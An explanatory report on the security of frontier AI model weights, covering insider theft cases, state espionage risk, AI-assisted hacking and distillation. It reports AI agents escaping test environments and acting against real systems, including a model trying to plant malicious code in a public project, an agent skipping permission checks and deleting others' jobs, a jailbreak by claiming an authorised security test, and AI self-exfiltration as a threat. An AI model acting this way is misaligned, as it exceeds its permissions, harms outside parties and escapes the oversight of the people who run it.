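AI agents broke out of tests and into real computer systems in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had turned off their safeguards against hacking. The models reached the internet because of a configuration mistake in a test environment run by another organisation.

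The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different kind of incident, in which it had deliberately given the models internet access. According to ai.rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times in late July, and in ten of those runs models took a total of 19 actions against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code accepted into a publicly shared software project.

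None of these incidents was a theft of weights. An agent typically sends commands to a test machine, while its weights stay on the separate servers that run the model. If the test machine turns out to have an internet connection, the agent can use it to attack other computers, but that doesn't give anyone a copy of the weights.

Anthropic's three cases show that a developer can be wrong about which machines are connected to the internet, and a limit on outgoing traffic depends on knowing this correctly. The evidence is indirect, though, because companies probably guard their weights more carefully than a test environment run by someone else. The British incident has even less to do with containment, since the institute had given the models the access they used, and it mainly shows what they will do with such access.

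In another supplier incident, in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several models. They had access to one of these, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that nobody accessed any weights and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, though the company took much longer to discover it.

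Anthropic also uses AI to monitor how its employees and their agents use its models. This monitoring covers all of one large category of agent traffic, but only 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic in which models use tools. A staff member from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

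In one monitoring failure, Anthropic wasn't logging the AI use of an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that could skip permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

The company noticed because the jobs were gone. Copying weights leaves nothing missing, so a company has to rely on its access controls, traffic limits and monitoring to detect the theft. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but that its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters.

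## What have spies and thieves taken from AI companies so far?

The best-documented theft from an AI developer happened at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. Google discovered this 19 months later, in late December 2023, a week before his last day at work. He took designs for the computers that train AI models, but no weights.

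### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding worked on software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual chips for AI, run efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential material about the data centres and the models that ran there. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts what he took into seven categories of trade secret:

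- Three concern Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit: the specifications of its main components, the design of the chips and of the machines built from them, and the software that manages them.
- Two concern Google's GPU machines and their software.
- Two concern a network card that Google designed to move large amounts of data quickly between machines, and the software for it.

The size of the theft depends on whether one counts files, pages or trade secrets. The first indictment, in March 2024, mentioned more than 500 files, and the second, in February 2025, more than 1,000. At the trial, prosecutors presented evidence of more than 2,000 stolen pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued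 105 of the documents were trade secrets.

Google logged its employees' file transfers and ran a system meant to detect confidential data leaving the company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Ding got past that system by copying text from the original files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. Google also compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in. While Ding was in China in December 2023, his former intern scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days so that he seemed to be working in the United States.

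Ding had ties to two Chinese companies and did not tell Google about either. In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Beijing startup called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. Ding then spent five months in China and met investors for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. In one document, Zhisuan cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

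His plan came apart within about five weeks, on the indictment's account:

- On 24 November 2023 Ding pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing.
- On 2 December he uploaded more files from China to a second personal account, and Google noticed.
- On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted every copy, and did not mention the earlier uploads.
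- On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.
- On 26 December he resigned.
- On 29 December Google learned about the Beijing pitch, cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads.
- On 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, the FBI searched his home.

Google had a record of Ding's uploads all along, but found them only when someone searched his history, three weeks after the company had caught him with other files. The U.S. Department of Justice says he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which must have been during those three weeks and after he signed the statement.

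Ding also drew attention to himself. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases show similar behaviour but "not quite as blatantly", since Ding sought investors and advertised the technology. An employee passing the same files to an intelligence service would have had no reason to speak at a conference, as Ding did.

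### Was China's government behind it?

On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of such proof but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

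The timing of the evidence was a problem for the prosecution. Under the judge's order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the question was what Ding knew or intended when he took the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. The indictment's main examples come from months later, in November and December 2023: a presentation that cited national AI policy, an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, and a company memo about selling to state agencies and universities. They suggest that Ding wanted state support once he had a company to promote, but not that anyone in the Chinese government sent him to get the files.

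On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a serious theft. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts.

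On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on five companies tied to Ding: Zhisuan, its investor MiraclePlus (a startup programme), and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets. Ding's lawyers had already told the court that Zhisuan was defunct, so the sanctions should do it little harm.

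China probably didn't gain much. Prosecutors said the documents would have let Ding skip large parts of designing an AI supercomputer. His lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The public record traces the files only to Ding's own accounts and computer. Even if a Chinese chip designer got them, a factory would still have to make the chips, and the export controls also restrict the machinery it would need.

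### What the case says about insiders

Ding was one man with a work laptop and ordinary access, which puts him in RAND's third class of attackers, along with other insiders. Prosecutors and the defence disagreed about how ordinary that access was. According to the indictment, Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work involved them, but the defence said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Both could be true, because Ding copied far more than the 105 documents prosecutors called trade secrets.

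His method would not have worked for weights, because nobody can paste a model into a notes application. Even if each of the 2,000 pages took up a full megabyte, they would total two gigabytes, a thousandth of a two-terabyte model. The case is better evidence about the theft of unpublished know-how, which fits into documents, and about how long a company can overlook an employee it has no particular reason to suspect.

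A second insider case is still before the courts. On 13 October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room. The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are allegations, and they concern conversations and travel plans. If true, they describe someone much closer to a government than Ding was.

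Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told the same outlet that staff had warned about security since before late 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. OpenAI says it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection. In August it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, which suggests its managers had come to share some of the concern.

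### Other known cases

The other public cases at AI and chip companies involved hacking, extortion or leaks. Only in the last three rows of the table did somebody obtain or pass on actual weights.

| Case | What the thief or leaker took | Who did it | Was a state behind it? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Designs for AI chips, networking and supercomputer software | Linwei Ding, an employee | Not proven; appeal pending | Google found the main uploads in December 2023, after his investor pitch |
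| OpenAI, 2023 | Details of its technology from staff discussions | An unidentified hacker | OpenAI thought not | OpenAI told staff in April 2023; the press reported it in July 2024 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Allegedly, information about executives' meetings and travel | Abdulrahman Alfozan, an employee, according to the charge | Alleged contact with a Saudi royal | OpenAI found a recorder; arrest in October 2026 |
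| Mercor, 2026 | Data from a supplier to AI developers | Criminal hackers | No known link | The company confirmed the breach after an extortion group's claims |
| NXP, 2017–20 | Chip designs | A hacking group linked to China | Probably | An investigation of a breach at an airline led to NXP |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Staff passwords and proprietary files | Lapsus$, an extortion group | No known link | Nvidia noticed, and the group published some of the files |
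| NovelAI, 2022 | Code and weights of an image generator | Unidentified hackers | No known link | The files appeared online |
| Meta, 2023 | Weights of LLaMA | Someone with access to a copy shared with researchers | No known link | The files appeared online about a week after the announcement |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | A customer's employee | No | The file appeared online |

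The New York Times, which revealed the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, reported that the hacker had entered an internal messaging system and read a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but a state that hides its tracks can look like a private individual, and the FBI was best placed to check.

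Mercor recruits specialists who write and grade training material for AI developers. Attackers got into its systems through a tampered version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program that connects other software to AI models. A supplier like Mercor wouldn't normally hold developers' weights, but it can hold clues to how several competing developers train their models, so one break-in could expose know-how from all of them.

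The intrusion at NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, looks most like the work of a patient state. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that hackers had been in its network for more than two years. NXP got the decisive clue from another organization's investigation.

The three cases involving weights show that copying a model does not always take a sophisticated attacker, but they provide little evidence of how well protected a frontier model would be today. Meta had shared LLaMA with outside researchers on request, so many people already had copies, and Mistral had given its model to a customer for early use. Neither company kept the file in the kind of restricted storage that Anthropic now describes.

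All three leaks also became known because the weights turned up in public. Extortion groups announce their thefts to get paid, and Ding advertised to attract investors. A spy wants none of this, so the public cases overrepresent thieves who had something to gain from being noticed.

### Does the silence mean that nobody has stolen a frontier model?

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' special committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and for an account of their defences. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French translation of a Reuters report by Alper, quotes Khanna's warning that a theft by China could wipe out the American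 lead with one click. None of the companies immediately responded to Reuters.

Alper adds that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights. No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. Even complete answers to Khanna would cover only attempts the companies had noticed.

There are good reasons why a theft might not become public:

- The victim may never notice, because nothing goes missing.
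- A company that does find out may prefer to keep quiet. It has customers to reassure, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to sell shares to the public. Investigators may also want the thief not to know that they are watching.
- A state that has stolen one model wants to keep its way in so that it can steal the next one. Boasting would cost it that access and invite sanctions.

Many of RAND's national security experts likewise described silence as normal for the most serious state attacks, though nobody outside can check this.

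Two things make it less likely that companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot have received stolen frontier weights. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models, which a developer would have less reason to do if it already had the weights. A Chinese company that offered a stolen model to customers would also risk someone recognising it by its answers. Both reasons apply much less to an intelligence service, which could keep a model on its own machines and tell very few people.

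The lack of known cases is more reassuring if a successful theft would probably have become public. Suppose you start with a 50 percent estimate that a state has stolen a frontier model, and you think a theft would have had a one-in-four chance of becoming public by now. The lack of known cases should then lower your estimate to about 43 percent. If the chance of a theft becoming public were nine in ten, your estimate should fall to about 9 percent. The first assumption is much closer to what RAND's experts say about state operations, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a model.

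Any theft of a recent model may also not have been discovered yet. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's uploads, and hackers stayed in NXP's network for more than two years. If a state copied a model in the summer of 2026, the public might not learn of it until 2028. The measured American lead is only six or seven months, so a government planning a pause could easily find out about a theft after the stolen model was out of date.

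### The F-35 plans

Thefts of military designs give some idea of what a determined state can do, because more of them have become public. In the best-known case, The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2009 that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the design and electronics of the F-35, an American fighter jet, and that former officials traced the attacks to China. The break-ins went back to at least 2007. The intruders encrypted the data as they took it, so investigators couldn't tell exactly what was taken. Officials did not think the intruders had reached the most sensitive information, such as data on flight controls and sensors, which was stored on computers without an internet connection.

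In 2015 the German magazine Der Spiegel published an American intelligence briefing, leaked by Edward Snowden, that listed radar designs and engine drawings among the losses. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data about American military aircraft. He had advised them on whom to target and which files to take.

The size of a model's weights protects them from theft only if someone limits or monitors the traffic leaving the network. In the case above, the intruders took several terabytes, about the size of the largest models' weights in 2024, from the networks of companies that were used to guarding military secrets.

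In other respects, weights should be harder to steal than aircraft plans. More than a thousand suppliers in several countries work on the F-35, and many need some of the drawings, whereas a developer can keep its weights with a handful of cloud partners. Half of a model's weights are also close to useless, while a thief can learn something from half of an aircraft's plans. But the contractors could take their most sensitive files offline, which a developer can't do with a model it sells over the internet.

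Fighter plans also stay valuable for longer than AI models. Air forces fly a fighter for decades, so plans that take two years to collect are still worth having. A frontier model loses much of its value within months, so a thief who needs two years to reach it will get an old one. A spy who has already spent those two years getting into a developer's network is much better placed, because he can wait there for the next model.

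Stolen weights would also be useful sooner than stolen fighter designs, because the model is already finished. The Chinese fighter that looks most like the F-35 first flew in 2012, and China's air force put a production version on public display only in 2024. Engineers had to develop engines, materials and factories in between, regardless of what they had learned from the Americans.

The F-35 case shows that Chinese hackers could take a very large and valuable secret from experienced defenders. But the case is famous because they succeeded, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many similar operations failed, so it is no basis for estimating a success rate.

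## How likely is a state to steal frontier weights?

In November 2024, the organisers of an AI security workshop in Berkeley asked participants whether a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Of the 27 who answered, 21 agreed, two disagreed and four were neutral. Dean used the result in his security forecast for AI 2027 and took it as a sign that the companies were far from ready for a state attacker.

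The 21 votes are 78 percent of the people who answered, not a 78 percent chance of theft. People who put the chance at 55 percent and people who put it at 95 percent should both have agreed. A fairly small yearly risk can also make a theft likely by 2030. If three companies each have an independent 4.5 percent chance of losing their weights each year, the chance of at least one theft over five years is about 50 percent.

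People who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about theft more than other security experts do. The question also covered every state, and a theft by Russia, for example, would not shorten the American lead over China unless Russia passed the model on.

Prediction markets provide a newer but less reliable estimate. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* stood at 41 percent. Manifold's users bet play money, and they had bet little of it on this question. The answer is yes only if OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta says before 2027 that it suffered a cyberattack and believes the attacker, who need not be a state, got the weights of a proprietary model.

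That price looks too high. If a theft has a one-in-four chance of becoming public, then even if one theft were certain, the chance of a disclosure would be only 25 percent. The traders must therefore have expected several thefts, or companies unusually willing to disclose them. Two automated traders that bet against a disclosure put the chance at 18 percent and about 25 percent.

These numbers mix two separate questions, whether a state could steal the weights and whether it would want them enough to try.

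### What a state could do

It is easier to judge whether a state could steal frontier weights than whether it would try. Anthropic said in August 2026 that no frontier developer could reliably stop a state that attacks through unknown software flaws, and China has plenty of hacking experience. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that China-related hacking rose 150 percent in 2024, and lists Microsoft and the US State Department among recent victims. Microsoft now hosts copies of Claude's weights, but it has many systems, and a break-in to one of them is weak evidence about the security of the machines that hold Claude.

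"Cannot reliably stop" could mean that one attack in ten succeeds or nine in ten. Dean's ratings don't show which is true either. His test requires a 95 percent chance of defeating a two-month attempt, so a company that fails might have a 90 percent chance or almost no chance. Even against a company that passes, six consecutive, independent attempts would give a state a 26 percent chance of getting the weights within a year.

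Dean's most specific numbers are about insiders. He assumes that at the end of 2024 about 0.5 percent of the employees with privileged access at the leading American company were compromised, meaning they were leaking secrets to China as spies or under pressure. He has the share rising to 1 percent, or 20 people out of 2,000, by the end of 2026. The starting figure roughly matches his estimate of the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project.

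If each privileged employee has a 0.5 percent chance of being a spy, a company with 1,000 such employees has a less than 1 percent chance of having no spies. With 100 such employees, that chance rises to about 61 percent. Cutting the number of people with access therefore greatly reduces the risk, even if the company gets no better at spotting spies.

The Manhattan Project may not be a good guide to the rate, though. Some of its best-known spies volunteered because they sympathised with the Soviet Union, which was then an American ally. Chinese intelligence may find fewer volunteers, but it may make up for the shortage with money and threats to relatives in China.

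Dean's percentages also concern know-how more than weights. He counts employees as privileged if they may see more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes of sensitive information from the past month. Such an employee could pass on a training method from memory but might have no way to copy several terabytes of weights.

In January 2025, ten participants in a second session estimated a 51 percent chance that 200 top researchers on a US government AI project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government chose the researchers to avoid this. They put the chance at about 32 percent for a Chinese project. The US estimate implies that roughly one researcher in 280 would be compromised. This is close to Dean's figure, but he drew on the same small circle of specialists, so the two estimates are hardly independent.

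Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, is 90 percent certain that spies are already inside the big AI companies, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*. Dean's assumptions imply an even higher probability. Neither claim implies that a spy has reached the weights.

### What investigators have seen

As of February 2026, Google's threat researchers had not seen "advanced persistent threat" groups (patient, well-resourced hackers who usually work for states) directly attack frontier models or generative AI products. They had seen private companies frequently try to copy models through their outputs (*Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI*, 2026).

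By September the same researchers were more worried. Their report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, covers a wide range of attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that both state-sponsored spies and extortion gangs increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a case in which thieves took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and demanded a ransom. However, those thieves wanted money, and the victim was not a frontier developer.

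Spies have also approached people who work on AI. Early in 2026 a woman befriended a Google AI engineer at a New York gym, invited him to dinner and turned up near his hotel the next day. Google's security team told him she was very probably a spy. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that suspected approaches of this kind at Google nearly doubled in a year and that many involved the AI division. Some of the increase could come from employees reporting more, since training makes them more likely to notice such approaches. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes OpenAI training that warns staff about seduction, cafe eavesdroppers and a friendly parent at the playground.

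The strongest recent insider case is now weaker evidence of state spying. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer charged over a hidden recorder, has pleaded not guilty, and Key4biz reports that prosecutors say they have no evidence he acted for a foreign government.

Official American warnings contain more evidence of foreign effort than of success. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, called the protection of AI secrets one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency counted about 2,900 foreign attempts in the 2025 fiscal year to get sensitive information or technology from companies and universities with security clearances, about 7 percent more than the year before. Those organisations work on all kinds of defence technology, so the count is not specific to AI. The most detailed official document on AI is *China-Based Artificial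 Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), from the NSA, CISA and FBI, but it concerns distillation rather than weight theft. It accuses six Chinese developers by name and says that the Chinese government was likely aware.

Foreign states are clearly trying to learn what American AI companies know, but there is weaker public evidence that any of them is trying to steal model weights in particular.

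### Reasons to steal a model

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that he calls hastily written, Banerjee argues that selling access to a stolen model is an obvious motive for theft but a poor one. A thief such as Russia has too few chips and too small a business to match OpenAI's prices. It might still make money from an excellent model that the owner had not released, but the owner could then release the model and undercut the thief.

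Public use would also expose the theft. A developer can train a model to respond in a peculiar way to a secret phrase that ordinary users will never type. If a suspiciously good model appears elsewhere, the developer can enter the phrase and check for that response.

A thief also learns little about how to train the next model, because, as Banerjee points out, weights reveal the architecture but not much else about the research behind the model. He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because the thief could ask it about them. A reader replied that developers probably keep such secrets out of the training data. Banerjee also expects that anyone able to steal the weights has already taken many of the secrets, in which case a hacker inside the network may copy the weights as an extra.

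Banerjee thinks states have the strongest motive to steal models that the public can't use yet. Suppose a developer has an in-house model that makes its AI research five times as fast. A state that copied the model could speed up its own research too, months before a weaker Chinese equivalent existed. If the model doesn't speed up research, Banerjee thinks it may be much less worth stealing. Nobody has shown publicly that a model with a fivefold effect exists, but Anthropic reported signs of faster research this year, so the motive is probably stronger than it was in 2025.

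A released model is less tempting to steal because China has other ways to get something similar. Chinese developers trail American ones by only about six and a half months, and they can distil the American models on sale. Stealing a released model helps China only until a Chinese model matches it.

Intelligence services also have reason to want restricted models for their hacking ability. Anthropic offers Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work. A service that had the weights could train away the safeguards and use the model to attack other countries from its own machines, where Anthropic couldn't monitor it. Banerjee's list also includes removing safeguards to use models for weapons development and mass surveillance.

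A state could also steal a model to sell it. Banerjee imagines a price of $100 million or more but doubts that the market is large, partly because free open-weight models are close behind the frontier. He assumes that only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would buy. China would then be an obvious customer, so a theft by another state could still reduce the American lead.

Banerjee's other two thieves are non-state actors: activists, who might publish a model because they believe everyone should have it, and an AI system, which might copy itself out. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, 14 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"…* gave a 7 percent chance that someone would confirm the agents had taken OpenAI weights.

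### What the thief risks

A state caught stealing weights faces diplomatic consequences, and probably economic ones. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and trade blacklisting were "on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounts to theft, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Washington would presumably respond more strongly to stolen weights. It could also retaliate in secret, for instance by sabotaging Chinese AI projects, as Dean expects.

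The threat of US punishment is weaker than it sounds, because Washington already restricts China's chip supply and accuses its developers of theft. Each punishment it uses over distillation leaves it fewer to deter weight theft. Beijing may also expect to deny a theft, as it has denied distillation, and it may not need to do so for some time. The ten participants in Dean's second session gave the US government only a 47 percent chance of discovering a 2027 theft within a month.

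Discovery would also make further thefts harder, because the victim and its competitors would tighten their security. Banerjee thinks a thief might therefore get only one chance, though he also says he wouldn't be surprised if there were many, because security is hard.

A spy with access to a developer's network gains little by stealing a model that will be replaced in four months, and risks losing that access. It makes more sense to wait for a model that is worth being caught for. The threat of a lockdown may therefore explain why nobody has stolen an ordinary model, but it gives little assurance that nobody will steal an exceptional one.

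A safety pause would give such a spy a good opportunity, because the developer would be studying its strongest model instead of replacing it. The model would stay valuable for longer, and the spy would have more time to copy it.

### Do AI hacking tools help the thief or the owner?

Hackers are already using AI agents to carry out attacks. The Israeli security firm Dream described an attack on Taiwan's government in early July 2026 as the first nearly autonomous AI attack on any government. Up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems over four days, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers got past the AI model's safeguards by claiming to be running an authorised security test. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) also reports that the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after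 they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development.

AI also makes attacks faster. In a case from Google's September report, attackers went from one compromised cloud account to a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours, with an AI system doing most of the scanning and fixing its own problems.

AI also makes attacks harder to trace. Lee notes that the companies behind Chinese models don't report on criminal use of their products. American providers can spot misuse of their services and close a hacker's account, but no provider monitors an open-weight model that a hacker runs on his own machine. This lowers the risk of exposure, which is one of the few things that deter a state.

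The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests also suggest that models can help attackers. Luz Ding and Mark Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, broke out of one of the institute's test environments. It did not go on to attack other companies' websites. The escape shows that a model can find an unintended opening. American models acted against real targets in the institute's July test. These results don't measure whether a model could get through the defences around a frontier developer's weights, and the institute did not test the models against a defender with its own AI tools.

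Defenders can also use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Google identified what it believes was the first attack prepared with an AI-developed "zero-day" exploit, which uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google says that finding it early may have prevented this.

Frontier developers are better placed to defend themselves than Taiwan's ministries. They have the strongest models before anyone else, and they can run thousands of copies to search their own code for flaws. Chinese hackers who rely on Chinese models work with tools about half a year older. In the autumn of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weakened offensive abilities, after Beijing proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. That might inconvenience criminals abroad, but China's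 security services can presumably get the full versions.

Most of the documented gains from AI are in volume and speed against ordinary targets, and China was already hacking at high volume. In August the US Justice Department seized the internet domains of a scanning platform that a Chinese contractor group had operated since 2018 for clients including the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. Human engineers had built the platform years before AI agents were useful. The group broke into Energy Department laboratories in 2024.

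AI agents help less with the hardest parts of stealing weights. They can't recruit a technician in person or send terabytes through a connection limited to one gigabyte a day. They should help weaker states more than China, which can already staff a large operation, but that still increases the number of thieves who might sell the weights.

Dean tentatively expects the balance between attackers and defenders to come close to favouring defenders in 2028, as both sides' AI agents keep inventing defences and fixing flaws. Until then, attackers probably have a modest advantage, because finding a flaw takes less time than repairing it on every machine in a large company. The advantage would grow if a state stole a leading model that was good at hacking, because it could use that model to prepare its next theft.

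### How small risks add up

None of this gives a reliable yearly probability, but an invented one can show how the risks combine. Suppose three companies have comparable models, and a state has a 20 percent chance of stealing each company's weights in any given year. Each company then has an 80 percent chance of avoiding theft in a given year. Over three years, there are nine chances for a theft, one per company per year. If these are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87 percent.

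At a 3 percent yearly chance, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.97⁹, or about 24 percent. The public evidence doesn't rule out either yearly chance.

The chance of at least one theft depends nearly as much on whether the risks to the three companies are independent as on the yearly chance of theft at each. The companies may use the same cloud provider or the same flawed software, so that an attack that works on one works on all of them. If Beijing decided to avoid the diplomatic risk, all three would be spared. The table shows the chance of at least one theft in three years under different illustrative assumptions.

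| Yearly chance per company | Every company and year independent | All three companies fall or hold together each year | The first year's result holds for all three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| 10% | 61% | 27% | 10% |
| 20% | 87% | 49% | 20% |

The last column assumes that the state either can and will steal the weights immediately, or never does. The truth is probably somewhere between the columns. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is equally likely to be 3 percent or 37 percent. The average is still 20 percent, but the chance of at least one theft in three years falls from 87 percent to about 61 percent, because whichever rate is correct applies to all the companies.

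The lockdown that follows a theft doesn't affect these figures, because it reduces the chance of a second theft and the table covers only the first.

If the risks are independent, a 20 percent yearly chance of theft at each of three companies would mean a 74 percent chance that a state had already stolen at least one model during 2025 and 2026. A 3 percent yearly chance would mean a 17 percent chance. No such theft is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, so it favours the 3 percent estimate only slightly.

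Real companies are not equally secure, unlike the three in the example. If two of the three each cut their yearly risk of theft from 20 percent to 3 percent and the third stays at 20 percent, the chance of at least one theft in three years falls from 87 percent to 57 percent. The third company alone has a 49 percent chance of a theft in that time. If it also cuts its yearly risk to 3 percent, the combined chance for all three companies falls to 24 percent.

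Even 57 percent is probably too low, because a state doesn't have to divide its effort equally. As two companies become harder to steal from, its hackers can shift their attempts to the third. The laggards that Thiergart described make this a realistic worry.

The least secure company matters only if its model is better than China's own. Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the American leader, so stealing from a company nine months behind would not move China forward. A model from a company two months behind could still gain China more than four months. The risk to the American lead therefore depends mostly on the least secure company within about half a year of the frontier, even if the leader has excellent security.

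## How much of the lead can be copied without stealing weights?

Chinese developers already copy a good deal from American ones without stealing weights. They read American research, hire people who have worked at American companies, and rent American chips abroad. They also train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation, which American companies and officials complain about most.

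### What distillation copies

Google researchers devised distillation in 2015 for models that recognise images and speech. They trained a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student kept much of the teacher's skill but cost less to run. Developers still do this with their own models. Google, for example, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini ones.

With today's language models, "distillation" usually means that a developer sends prompts to another company's model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) describes it as a way to make training data. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. A developer that wants a model to repair software, for example, can give Claude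 50,000 broken programs, discard the repairs that don't work and train on the rest. This is much cheaper than paying programmers to write the repairs.

The student model learns only what the teacher model's answers show. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale, because it only lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of a longer process. The developer still needs a capable model to start from, and therefore the chips, data and engineers to make one. Someone who steals the weights gets the finished model, including any abilities that a distiller's questions would have missed.

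How much a student model learns depends on its size and on the skill, and small models learn narrow skills much better than wide knowledge. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares DeepSeek's R1 model with smaller Qwen models trained on its outputs. R1 scored 97.3 percent on a set of maths problems and 71.5 percent on graduate-level science questions. A student with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) scored 94.3 and 62.1 percent. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion, still scored 83.9 percent in maths but only 33.8 percent in science, where guessing would score 25 percent.

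Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks that a program can mark. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's point that strong reasoning usually takes a lot of this training, so a developer that distils still has to build the tasks and pay for the computing.

### Evidence that Chinese companies do it

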